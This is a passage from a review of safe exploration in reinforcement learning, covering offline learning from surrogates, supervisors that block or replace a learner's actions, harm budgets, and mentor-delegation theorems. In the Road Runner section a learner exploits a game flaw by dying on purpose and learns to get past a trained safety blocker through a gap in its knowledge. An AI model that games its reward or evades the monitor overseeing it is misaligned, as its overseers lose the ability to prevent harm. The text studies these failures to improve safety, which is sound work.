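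The most effective remedy was to let the passive learner play. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of its training data came from its own games and disappeared at 50%, whereas in Hibbard's design none of the learner's data comes from its own actions.

These experiments used a learning method without pessimism or other protection against unfamiliar actions, so they do not prove that all offline learning will fail. The results also depended on the game. Passive learning worked well in Pong, but a learner least needs a surrogate in environments like this, where the player has only three actions and can often take any of them without lasting consequences.

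### Learning from a teacher without deliberate exploration

Demonstrations can be enough to begin with if the learner may later test its own policies. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train an autonomous helicopter. The standard algorithms with proven guarantees would have sent it into every poorly understood situation, including some that would make it crash. Abbeel and Ng replaced this exploration with the following procedure:

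1. A teacher performs the task several times, and the learner records the states and actions.
2. The learner fits an environment model to all the data so far and finds the policy that does best in the model.
3. The learner tries this policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the learner adds the new data and returns to step 2.

The learner always tries the policy it thinks is best, never taking an action merely to see what will happen, and it learns from its failures. After enough demonstrations, its model accurately predicts how well the teacher's policy would do. The learner's chosen policy looks at least as good in the model, since the learner could have chosen the teacher's. If the chosen policy does worse in reality, it must have reached some state and action that the model predicts badly. The new data improve the model at that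 point, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate for the states and actions the learner's policy reaches.

Write U(π) for the expected total reward of the learner's final policy and U(π_T) for the teacher's. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α

where the designer chooses the permitted shortfall α and the permitted probability of failure δ. The number of rounds grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, the length of the task, the maximum reward and the size of the world.

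A polynomial can still be very large. For a finite world with |S| states, |A| actions, H steps per trial and a maximum reward of R per step, the proof requires at least

(4096 × |S|³ × |A| × H⁵ × R³ / α³) × log(256 × H² × R × |S|³ × |A| / (δα))

demonstrations. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 17 trillion. The number is sufficient for the proof and probably far more than the method needs, but it means that the theorem can't tell an engineer when to stop collecting demonstrations.

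The theorem assumes that the designer knows the reward for every state. The world must have a finite number of states and actions, or its next state must be a linear function of the action and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. Each trial also starts afresh, so a crash affects only the rest of that trial. In the Heaven or Hell problem, by contrast, the learner could never recover from its first mistake.

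A poor teacher can still provide adequate demonstrations if it happens to visit the right states, because the demonstrations only have to make the model accurate for at least one good policy.

Abbeel and Ng expected best-guess policies to be gentler than deliberate exploration, and they had flown dozens without seeing one jerk the helicopter violently back and forth. But they did not prove that such policies are safe. The learner corrects its model by reaching situations where the model is wrong, and some of those may be fatal. Exploration is also dangerous when a human does it for the learner. Their helicopter first crashed while a human pilot was exploring its limits by moving the controls through their full range, and the strain broke the rotor head apart in mid-air.

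### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

Offline learners have since managed much longer tasks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4, a system with a division of labour similar to Hibbard's. It first learns an environment model from recordings of the video game Minecraft. It then learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards, and finally practises inside the model. Each practice run begins from a recorded situation, and training penalises the policy for straying too far from the recorded behaviour.

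Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only offline data. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 substantially outperformed an earlier offline agent from OpenAI with a hundredth of the data. It needed recorded actions for only a small part of its training video and could get most of its knowledge from the rest.

This is good evidence that a learner can improve on recorded behaviour by practising in a model. But Minecraft is a favourable case because characters come back to life after dying. Players can therefore take risks that a careful surrogate would avoid, and their recordings can show the consequences.

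No offline method works best everywhere. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets from simulated robots, navigation tasks and Atari games. The best algorithm varied by environment, and careful tuning often changed the rankings. Simply imitating the recorded actions worked much better after tuning than it had in an earlier comparison.

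Tuning a learner is a problem for safety if the designer tests candidate policies in the real environment, because those tests are a form of exploration. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses research on this practice, including unreported tests. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a method, TOReL, that chooses the settings from recorded data alone. Its predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. A designer with a dangerous machine would also need to know in advance whether the predictions would be reliable for their task.

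### Adding the learner's own actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, measured what a learner gains from trying alternatives to an expert's choices. The learners were language agents, which are language models that take actions such as clicking on web pages. The experiments began with records of expert behaviour. At each recorded state, the model proposed several other actions, carried them out and observed what happened next, without receiving any reward.

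Zhang and colleagues used these observations in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learned to predict the result of each action before it learned to imitate the expert. For example, it might learn that entering an invalid date on a travel site produces an error message. In self-reflection, the model compared the results of its own action and the expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trained on the explanation together with that action.

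The experiments covered three models and eight benchmarks, including household tasks described in text, travel planning and online shopping. Both methods beat plain imitation for every model on every benchmark, by 0.6 to 18.4 percentage points. The largest gain came in a simulated online shop, where implicit world modelling raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. The methods helped much less with difficult web navigation, where success rates stayed below 9%.

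Data from the learner's own actions also replaced some of the expert data. In the online shop, a model trained on one eighth of the demonstrations and its own experience did better than one that imitated all of them. The benefit extended to unfamiliar household tasks, where the largest model's success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1%.

Another comparison shows that observing the results of the alternative actions mattered. Zhang and colleagues had the largest model explain the expert's actions without seeing those results. Training on these explanations reduced its success rate in the shop from 47.3% to 25.0%, whereas self-reflection raised it to 58.2%. They also trained the model to prefer the expert's actions to its own alternatives, again without using the results. This raised the rate to 53.1% at best, and training soon became unstable.

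These findings agree with those of Ostrovski and colleagues, although the systems are very different. In both, the learner benefited from seeing the effects of actions it was inclined to take. An expert's record may contain few such actions, because the expert doesn't make the learner's mistakes.

The actions in these benchmarks could do no real damage. A wrong purchase in a simulated shop spends no real money, and the researchers could try several actions from the same point. A real bank transfer to the wrong person may be irreversible. If a supervisor blocked such actions, the learner would still have no experience of its most dangerous mistakes.

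### Abilities the surrogates lacked

A system far more capable than its human-level surrogates could take actions they could not, so it would have zero coverage of those actions no matter how long it had watched the surrogates.

Suppose surrogate pilots fly a drone at up to 60 km/h, and engineers later give the learner a version that can reach 120 km/h. If the new drone's wings shake violently above 90 km/h, the surrogates' record won't show it. Models with and without the shaking may fit the record equally well, and Hibbard's rule would choose the shorter one, which probably leaves the shaking out. A pessimistic learner would be safer because it would not exceed 60 km/h, but it would gain nothing from the faster drone.

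The same difficulty arises in dealings with people. A record of surrogates who each talk to one person may show how individuals respond to advice, but it does not show what happens when one system advises a million people at once and they all sell the same shares. The learner might predict some of this from economics or earlier financial panics, but it would be relying on its model in conditions that no surrogate had tested.

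A learner could at least pick up good ways to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems can learn how to experiment from recorded data alone, then use experiments to discover causes once they are allowed to act. Explanations in the data help. The paper's tests used simplified settings. According to the paper, active learning can be much more effective, and hidden causes remain a problem for passive learners.

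The drone might learn from test pilots' records to increase its speed a little at a time and slow down at the first vibration. But it would have to run these tests itself after the hand-over, with no surrogate to take the risk. A more cautious designer would at first limit the learner to actions the surrogates had tried, then gradually allow new ones while someone stood ready to intervene.

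## How have supervisors replaced a learner's actions in practice?

A designer who uses a supervisor must decide who it will be, what will trigger an intervention and what the learner will record when one happens. Researchers have built several such systems, mostly in games and simulators. The triggers range from a state the learner has never encountered to a prediction that it will do too much harm. The researchers counted accidents during training and measured how well the learner performed at the end.

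### Unfamiliar states

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used a hand-written controller that could do a task safely but not well. The learner stores states, each paired with an action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored state. If the two are close enough, it takes the stored action with a little random noise, so that it tries something slightly new. If no stored state is close enough, the controller acts until the learner returns to familiar states. The controller is strictly speaking a mentor, because a fixed rule determines when it acts.

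The memory starts empty, so at first the controller takes every action and the learner stores each one. In a simulated parking task, the learner could handle almost every step from memory after 40 to 50 attempts, and the car didn't hit anything during those attempts.

A record of the controller's behaviour was not enough to prevent crashes. García and Fernández had another learner store all 600,000 examples of what the controller did during 100 flights of a simulated helicopter. When this learner flew by copying the nearest example, it crashed continually because its small errors added up until it reached states far from any example. The distance rule helps because the controller takes over in those states, and the learner stores the controller's response.

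Once the learner can copy the controller, it uses the noise to look for improvements. Only attempts that earn nearly as much reward as the best one so far can change its memory. With more noise, the learner finds improvements faster but has more accidents, so the designer has to choose how much risk to accept.

In the parking task, García and Fernández averaged their results over ten runs of 500 attempts each. Without noise, the car never crashed and never improved. The noise level that earned the most reward led to 78.8 crashes per run, or about one in every six attempts. The learner then averaged a reward of about 6.1 per attempt, compared with 4.75 for the controller, and it found a shorter way round an obstacle. Ten times as much noise caused many more crashes and lowered the reward.

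The helicopter learner could improve without crashing. It received a smaller penalty the closer it hovered to a target position. With moderate noise, it averaged a penalty of about 36,000 per flight over 5,000 flights, compared with about 78,000 for the controller, and never crashed. More noise reduced the penalty to about 15,000, close to the best that any method achieved, but some of those flights ended in crashes.

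Distance from past experience is only a rough guide to danger. After the learner had copied the controller, García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering. The car kept colliding, even though the learner added no noise of its own and the controller still took over in unfamiliar states.

### Actions that a person judges dangerous

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person supervised a program as it learned three Atari games, checking each proposed action before it took effect. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty instead of the game's reward. The researchers slowed the games down to give the person time to intervene.

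A person can't watch the whole of training, so after about four and a half hours a neural network, the blocker, took over from the person. For every step of the human phase, the researchers had stored the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. They used this data to train the blocker to make the same decisions, then ran the games at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the blocker supervising.

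The blocker gave each action a score and blocked those above a threshold. A low threshold blocks more dangerous actions but also blocks harmless ones. The researchers started with a low threshold and raised it until the learner could make progress in the game. The human supervisor also specified which action the blocker should substitute.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, the learner must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

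The unsupervised learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervision reduced this to zero in Pong and Space Invaders, where the learner still played well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

A supervisor could prevent all these catastrophes at the last moment, for example by turning the paddle back just before it reached the forbidden zone. By contrast, a player about to lose a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor would have to understand the game much better to prevent that mistake, and Saunders and colleagues did not attempt this. They also estimated that their method would take years of a person's time in some other Atari games.

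### Why the blocker had to stay

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a penalty alone would prevent catastrophes. After the same period of human supervision, they gave another learner a large penalty for every catastrophe but no longer blocked its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than a learner without supervision but never stopped causing them, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty was larger than anything it could gain from a catastrophe. The learner with a blocker also earned much more reward overall.

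The researchers traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. A neural network can lose what it learned from old experience as it trains on new experience. Once the learner stopped entering the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalty. Its probability of choosing the forbidden move then varied from one in a billion to three in ten, even after it had mastered the game.

The supervised learner kept attempting the forbidden move about once every 80 games, and the blocker stopped it each time. The attempts ended when the researchers stopped training it and had it always choose its preferred action. When it always chose its preferred action but kept training, it attempted the move more often, about once every 13 games. Its mistakes therefore came mainly from continued learning, not from randomness in its choices. A long period of good behaviour is weak evidence that such a learner no longer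 needs its supervisor.

### How the blocker failed in Road Runner

The failure began with a flaw in the game that makes a player who dies at the right moment on the first level repeat part of it. A learner can score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master, so learners often learn to die on purpose. An early version of the blocker prevented most of these deaths at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to its level without supervision.

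Videos showed that the learner had found a new way to get killed by the coyote, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the blocker missed the danger because the bird looks different in this position from anywhere else in the game.

The learner could get past the blocker without knowing that it existed. It tried many actions, and because the game gave a large reward for a death that the blocker missed, training reinforced the actions that got past it. The learner came to favour actions that exploited a gap in the blocker's knowledge, one that would rarely have mattered in ordinary play. The researchers had tested the blocker on examples held out from its training, but these came from the human phase, before the learner had found the corner.

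Saunders and colleagues then looked through the 20,000 frames in the blocker's training data and found labelling mistakes. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell by 95%, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not stop.

In Pong, the blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even by a learner that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering it. It did the same for several other learners whose play was not in its training data. The danger in Pong is simple because the forbidden zone is always in the same place, whereas the coyote in Road Runner can catch the bird in many ways.

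### Returning the learner to safety

If engineers know where the danger is, they can mark off a region around it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) designed an automatic instructor that moves the learner to a safe state whenever it enters such a region. They compare this to catching a child who is falling off a bicycle. The instructor does not need to know how to do the task, but someone must define the region and provide a way to move the learner to safety.

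If every route to an unsafe state passes through the marked region, the learner cannot reach an unsafe state, whatever it does. It earns no reward for a step on which the instructor rescues it, and each rescue counts towards a limit so that it learns to act safely without them.

The instructor also learns which of several kinds of rescue to use at each stage of training. It tries a plan on one learner, measures how well that learner performs at the end, and improves the plan for the next.

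Turchetta and colleagues tested an instructor's rescues in Frozen Lake, where a learner crosses a grid full of hazards and slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. One rescue moved the learner back one step, while another returned it to the start. Learners that were always returned to the start did not explore enough to reach the goal. Learners that were only moved back a step did reach it, but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would have been fatal without the instructor. The plan the instructor had after working with 30 learners gave the best results. It began with one-step rescues and later switched to returning learners to the start.

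In Lunar Lander, the learner had to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground whose height it could not sense. The instructor used two funnel-shaped boundaries around the pad, one narrow and one wide. When the craft crossed a boundary, or came down on the pad too fast or at too steep an angle, the instructor moved it to safety and set its speed to zero. The average results for ten learners under each plan were:

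| Plan | Crashes and other failures in training | Successful landings in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No instructor | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Narrow funnel, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

Every plan with an instructor prevented nearly all failures during training. The choice of plan mostly affected what the learner could do afterwards. With the narrow funnel alone, the learner never saw large parts of the environment, so it learned quickly but soon stopped improving.

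Learners that had trained safely with an instructor still failed about one landing in ten when tested without it, roughly as often as learners that had never had one. Those trained with both funnels failed on 10.5% of landings, compared with 7.9% for learners that had never had an instructor. Among learners with noisy sensors, the order was reversed, with failure rates of 10.5% and 11.8% respectively.

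The instructor also had a power that few real supervisors have, because a simulator can stop a falling spacecraft by changing a number. In reality, someone would need equipment to catch it. Turchetta and colleagues accept that such equipment may be available only during training. They give the example of a motion-capture laboratory, which can prevent collisions as long as the robot stays inside.

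### Actions that an expert would be unlikely to take

A supervisor that can do the task itself can compare the learner's choices with its own. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a trained driving program as the expert in a simulator with traffic, cones and warning triangles. At each step, the learner proposes how to steer, accelerate or brake. The expert policy E gives the probability E(a|s) that the expert would take the proposed action a in state s. If this probability is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the learner's action; otherwise, it carries out the expert's.

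Suppose the road bends left and the learner proposes to go straight on. If the expert would do that only 1% of the time, below a threshold η of 5%, the expert takes over. It would also take over if the learner's action were safe but unusual. This rule still worked better than a hand-written one that intervened whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Learners trained with the expert's probabilities completed 85% of their test drives, compared with 57% for those trained with the hand-written rule.

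The threshold determines how much freedom the learner has. At η = 0 the learner drives without any supervision, and at η = 1 the expert takes every action, acting as a surrogate. The learner's performance declined as Peng and colleagues raised η above 0.05. Part of the decline may come from their method's limit on how often the expert may intervene, which disrupts training if the expert never returns control. They needed the limit because without it the learner drove straight for the edge of the road and completed no test drives.

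The learner trains on both its own driving and the expert's. Where the expert took over, training raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the actions the learner would have chosen.

Peng and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the risk during training. Let ε be the highest probability, in any state, that the expert takes an unsafe action. Let γ be the discount factor, which gives less weight to later events, and let K be the largest range of actions that the threshold lets through in any state. Then the expected number of failures V, discounted over time, satisfies

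V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

If an expert makes an unsafe choice once in a million steps, and γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the first factor is 0.0001, which is the limit on risk for the expert driving alone. The second factor is 1 + 20 + 99 = 120, so the proven limit for the supervised learner is 120 times as high. The proof also requires the expert to be this safe in every state, including those that only an unskilled learner would reach.

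The experimental results were better than the proof guarantees. After the equivalent of 11 hours of driving, the learner performed about as well as its expert, with almost no collisions during training. When Peng and colleagues substituted experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their own drives, collisions in training increased and the learner drove worse afterwards.

### The same expert as supervisor or surrogate

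Peng and colleagues also had the expert drive alone for 250,000 steps and trained other learners on the record, as one would with a surrogate. The supervised learner had about 200,000 steps. All of them then drove on roads they had not seen before, without help:

| Driver | Successful drives | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| Learner supervised by the expert | 85% | 0.56 |
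| Offline learner trained on the expert's record | 72% | 0.24 |
| Imitator trained on the expert's record | 57% | 0.13 |
| Learner with no expert, trained to limit collisions | 65% | 2.21 |

The learners trained only on the expert's recorded driving collided least but reached their destination less often than the supervised learner. The imitator drove more cautiously, averaging 15 km/h compared with the supervised learner's 28 km/h, which may partly explain these results. The supervised learner benefited from its own attempts, much as the passive learners in Atari games improved once they could play.

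Replacing all of the learner's actions with this expert's would not have made data collection safer either. The expert had 1.26 collisions per drive when it drove alone, and Peng and colleagues report a lower rate when it supervised the learner.

In a smaller version of the comparison, run on a single map, a human expert sat at a steering wheel and took over when a drive looked dangerous. After 15,000 steps, the supervised learner completed 90% of its test drives, and the total harm during training was 6.14, where each collision counts as 1. A learner without an expert needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a total harm of 452.5. The human's involvement therefore cut the harm by a factor of about 74, with a factor of roughly 6 coming from safer driving at each step and 12 from faster learning.

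The human expert also drove 15,000 steps alone, and an imitator trained on this data failed every test drive. Plain imitation makes poor use of such data, so the failure is only weak evidence against surrogates. A learner that uses the data to build a model of the environment may do much better.

ReQueST, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019, takes this approach and comes closest to Hibbard's design. People explore the environment, and the system learns a model of it from their recordings. People also give feedback on which states are unsafe, so nobody has to formally define safe behaviour. The learner acts for itself only after training with the model and this feedback.

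*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports that ReQueST trained an agent in a three-dimensional environment with about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. That amount could fall close to zero if the people who gather the data can avoid unsafe behaviour themselves. The data could also come from recording people at work they are already doing, so that training adds no danger, but these recordings would have the same gaps in coverage as any surrogate's record.

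The method also requires people to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states. Some tasks need more accurate environment models than the one in this experiment, and the paper does not establish what difficulties would arise with a real robot.

### A budget for harm

If the learner has an environment model, it can also use the model to decide when it needs help. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that they have trained in a simulator or on old data. The designer gives each kind of harm a cost and sets a budget d for each trial. Before the learner takes an action a in state s, the system checks whether

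C + γ^t × Q(s,a) < d

Here C is the cost so far and t is the number of steps taken. Q(s,a) is a deliberately high estimate of the future cost if the learner takes this action and the cautious policy chooses every action after that. If the sum would reach the budget, the cautious policy acts instead of the learner.

Suppose, ignoring the discount, that a model car has a cost budget of 10 and has already used 6. The learner proposes to cut close to an obstacle. If the estimated future cost is 3, the total is 9 and the car may go ahead. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy steers instead. This rule lets the learner take actions that the cautious policy never would.

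Wendl and colleagues obtain the high estimate by training several neural networks to predict what happens next. Where the networks disagree, the system adds to the estimated cost. As the system collects data, the networks disagree less and the learner gains more freedom. García and Fernández's learner handed over control in unfamiliar states, but in Wendl and colleagues' system unfamiliarity only raises the estimated cost, so the learner can still enter an unfamiliar state if it has enough of the budget left.

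The learner practises inside its environment model, where its mistakes do no harm. A practice run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over in reality. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there, so it benefits from avoiding a takeover only if it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, because data from these situations improve the model.

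Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every trial. They also prove that the total regret over N trials grows roughly in proportion to √N times a factor that depends on how complicated the environment is. If that factor barely changes, 100 times as many trials produce about ten times the total regret, so the average regret per trial falls to about a tenth.

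These results require a cautious policy that is actually safe and an environment that varies smoothly with the state and action. The budget limits expected harm but does not rule out an accident. A budget of 0.01 crashes per trial still allows up to ten expected crashes in 1,000 trials. Like Abbeel and Ng's theorem, the guarantee assumes that each trial starts afresh. Wendl and colleagues describe learning without such resets as an unsolved problem.

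In simulated tests, the researchers trained the cautious policy under slightly wrong physical assumptions and then moved it to the correct environment. The system stayed within its budget in all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It also stayed within budget when it started from a policy trained on two million recorded steps, and in a balancing task where it saw only small greyscale images.

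Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and its controller made 60 decisions a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the system stayed within the safety limit throughout training and finished with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward.

### Harm during training and final performance

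| System | Who acts, and when | What the learner records | Harm during training | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | A hand-written controller, in unfamiliar states | The controller's actions and its own best attempts | Parking: from 0 to 78.8 crashes in 500 attempts as noise rose to the most rewarding level | Parking: highest reward with 78.8 crashes |
| Saunders and colleagues | A person, then a trained blocker, when an action looks catastrophic | A penalty for the blocked action | None in Pong and Space Invaders; Road Runner deaths cut by a factor of 50 | More reward than with penalties alone |
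| Turchetta and colleagues | An automatic instructor, when the learner enters a marked region | A rescue that earns nothing and counts towards a limit | Lunar Lander: 1.6 failures, against 1,228.8 | 88.4% success, against 90.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | A driving program or a person; the program acts when it finds an action too improbable | Its own driving and the expert's | With a human expert: cost of 6.14, against 452.5 | With a human expert: 90% success, against 94% |
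| *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* | People, throughout data collection | People's recordings and feedback | About a tenth of the usual unsafe behaviour | A trained agent in a 3D environment |
| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy, when the forecast cost reaches the budget | Everything that happened, whoever acted | Within budget in all tasks | Real car: about twice the cautious policy's reward |

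The reductions in harm are large, but they can't be used to rank the systems because the baselines, tasks and definitions of harm differ. Saunders and colleagues compared their Atari learners with unrestrained ones, while the driving learner that incurred a cost of 452.5 was already training to avoid collisions.

Training safely usually reduced final performance only slightly. The supervised learners in Lunar Lander and the driving trial came within a few percentage points of those that crashed while learning, and some learners outperformed the policies that supervised them. The parking task was an exception because the learner had to accept crashes to get the most reward.

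Supervisors gave complete or nearly complete protection where the danger was simple or someone had described it in advance. The game Road Runner was harder, and its remaining death rate would matter much more if death were permanent. A supervised learner would then survive for 10,000 frames on average, compared with 200 without supervision, but training took more than 16 million frames.

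## When should the learner hand over the choice, and what can be proved?

A supervisor checks every action, but a mentor acts only when the learner, or a fixed rule, hands over the choice. The rule must trigger when the learner faces a danger it has never met, and should trigger less often as the learner gains experience. Several researchers have designed such rules and proved theorems about them. Most of their learners need far too much computing to build, and some could not run on any computer. The theorems still show which assumptions about the mentor and the world are enough for safe learning.

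### Actions the mentor might never take

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved what she believed to be the first regret bound for a learner that may meet traps and can delegate actions to a mentor. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and actions and that the learner knows the reward for each state. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves, and one of them is true.

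In every state, the mentor must avoid actions that reduce what anyone could achieve in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It must also have a probability greater than a fixed number ε of taking some action that is optimal in the long run. A mentor that meets both conditions can still perform badly. For example, a mentor that picks slot machines at random meets them if no choice of machine is dangerous.

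The learner regularly picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the mentor would never take that action in this situation. If one does, the learner delegates to the mentor. Otherwise it acts, because under every remaining hypothesis the mentor sometimes takes that action, and the mentor takes only safe actions.

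Suppose a drone can fly over a wood or through a gap in it. Under hypothesis A, the gap is clear, flying through it is the only optimal action, and the mentor does so more than 10% of the time. Under hypothesis B, cables cross the gap and the mentor never enters it. If the learner assigns A and B equal probability, it delegates whenever it would otherwise fly through the gap. If the mentor then flies through, that rules out B, and the learner may use the gap itself. If the mentor instead flies over the wood 50 times in a row, the probability of A falls to about 0.5%.

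A surrogate's record cannot answer such a question, because an action the surrogate never tried may be deadly, or the surrogate may simply have overlooked it. Here the second condition removes that doubt by ensuring that the mentor does not overlook the best action for long.

The learner drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Without this step, it would have to keep delegating as long as any hypothesis, however unlikely, counted against an action. But the step also creates a small chance of dropping the true hypothesis.

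Kosoy compares the learner with the best possible policy from the start, so a trap counts against it in full. Scaled so that the largest possible regret is 1, the regret is at most

C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

for any γ close enough to 1. N is the number of hypotheses, |A| the number of actions, t a measure of what recoverable mistakes cost, and C a constant. The discount factor γ sets the learner's horizon, since roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps matter to it. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the limit on regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

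The learner can therefore do far better than its mentor. A learner that always delegated would be safe, but it would never improve if its mentor were the random slot-machine player.

The formula guarantees little over short periods. The worst possible regret is 1. If there are ten hypotheses and five actions, with ε = 0.1, C = 1 and no loss from recoverable mistakes, the limit falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds about 35 million steps. With twenty hypotheses, the horizon would have to be about 80 times as long. The learner may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

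Designers would also find it hard to list the hypotheses, because the list must include an accurate description of both the world and the mentor. The mentor must know where all the traps are. If the same action is fatal under one hypothesis and necessary under another, the mentor has to know which hypothesis is true.

### A mentor who makes random mistakes

An earlier version of the theory, from 2017, let the mentor take any action, with worse actions less likely. One objection is that if the mentor has some chance of entering a trap each time it acts, the learner has some chance of ending up there, and the loss grows in proportion to the remaining time.

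The theorem considers longer and longer horizons, with a different mentor for each, rather than a single mentor acting forever. A trap does more harm when more time remains, so the mentor for a longer horizon is less likely to enter it, and the probability goes to zero as the horizon grows.

The number β measures how careful the mentor is. If an action gives up a fraction x of the attainable value, the mentor chooses it with probability at most e^(−βx) times that of its most likely action. The theorem requires β to grow faster than the two-thirds power of the horizon. Suppose the horizon is 10,000 steps and β is 1,000. A trap gives up all the attainable value, so its probability is at most e^(−1000) times that of the most likely action, which is effectively zero. An action that wastes one step gives up only 1/10,000 of the value, so the mentor may choose it up to 90% as often as its most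 likely action. The mentor could therefore waste nearly half its steps and still be careful enough for the theorem.

The reply is mathematically sound, but a human pilot does not become more careful because engineers have extended a drone's service life. With a real mentor, safety would have to depend more on delegating rarely. If the mentor makes a fatal mistake in one of every 100,000 delegated steps, 100 delegations carry about a 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake, and a million would almost certainly include one.

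### Asking in order to learn

A learner with a finite list of hypotheses can check each one before it acts. Cohen and colleagues wanted a learner that could face any environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. Some of these environments will make almost any action fatal, so the learner needs another basis for deciding when to ask its mentor. Their learner, Mentee, asks more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's behaviour.

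Mentee keeps two sets of beliefs, one about the environment and one about the mentor's policy. It updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, but those about the mentor only after the mentor has acted. To decide whether to ask, it imagines the mentor taking over for periods of various lengths and estimates how much its beliefs would change. Write w for its belief in a particular combination of environment and mentor policy before such a period, and w′ for its belief afterwards. The information gain is

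the sum of w′ × log(w′/w) over all combinations

Suppose Mentee has only two combinations to consider, and one period with the mentor would show which is true. If it thinks them equally likely, the expected information gain is 1 bit. If it is already 99% sure of one, the expected gain is about 0.08 bits, so Mentee has much less reason to ask.

Under this rule, the requests taper off without a fixed schedule, because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and each useful period reduces it. If it started with 10 bits, it could expect at most 100 periods that each provide 0.1 bits of information. A fixed schedule could end the exploration too soon, because some features of an environment may be observable only at rare moments.

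When Mentee does not ask, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero. The mentor may be far from optimal. The proof requires that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee's horizon does not keep growing.

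In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, an approximate version of Mentee outperformed both its mentor and existing learners guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. One simple environment is limited evidence, but the result shows that a learner of this type can surpass its mentor in practice, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it will catch up.

Even this guarantee doesn't account for earlier mistakes, as Plaut and colleagues point out, so a Mentee that had crashed its drone could still match its mentor.

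The rule for asking does not prevent such a crash. Mentee asks because the mentor's behaviour would be informative, and an action can be dangerous even when the mentor has nothing more to teach. Suppose Mentee can already predict everything the mentor would do. If its beliefs then favour a manoeuvre the mentor has never tried, it will carry it out.

### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) changed how the learner chooses its own actions. The learner collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then judges each policy by the collected model in which that policy does worst, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

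Suppose the pessimistic learner has three models, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A new manoeuvre has a value of 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, while the usual route has a value of 0.5 in all three. An ordinary learner averages over the models, values the manoeuvre at 0.81 and tries it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic learner must keep all three models, so the manoeuvre's worst case is 0 and it takes the usual route. With β = 0.85, the first two models are enough, so it ignores the third and tries the manoeuvre.

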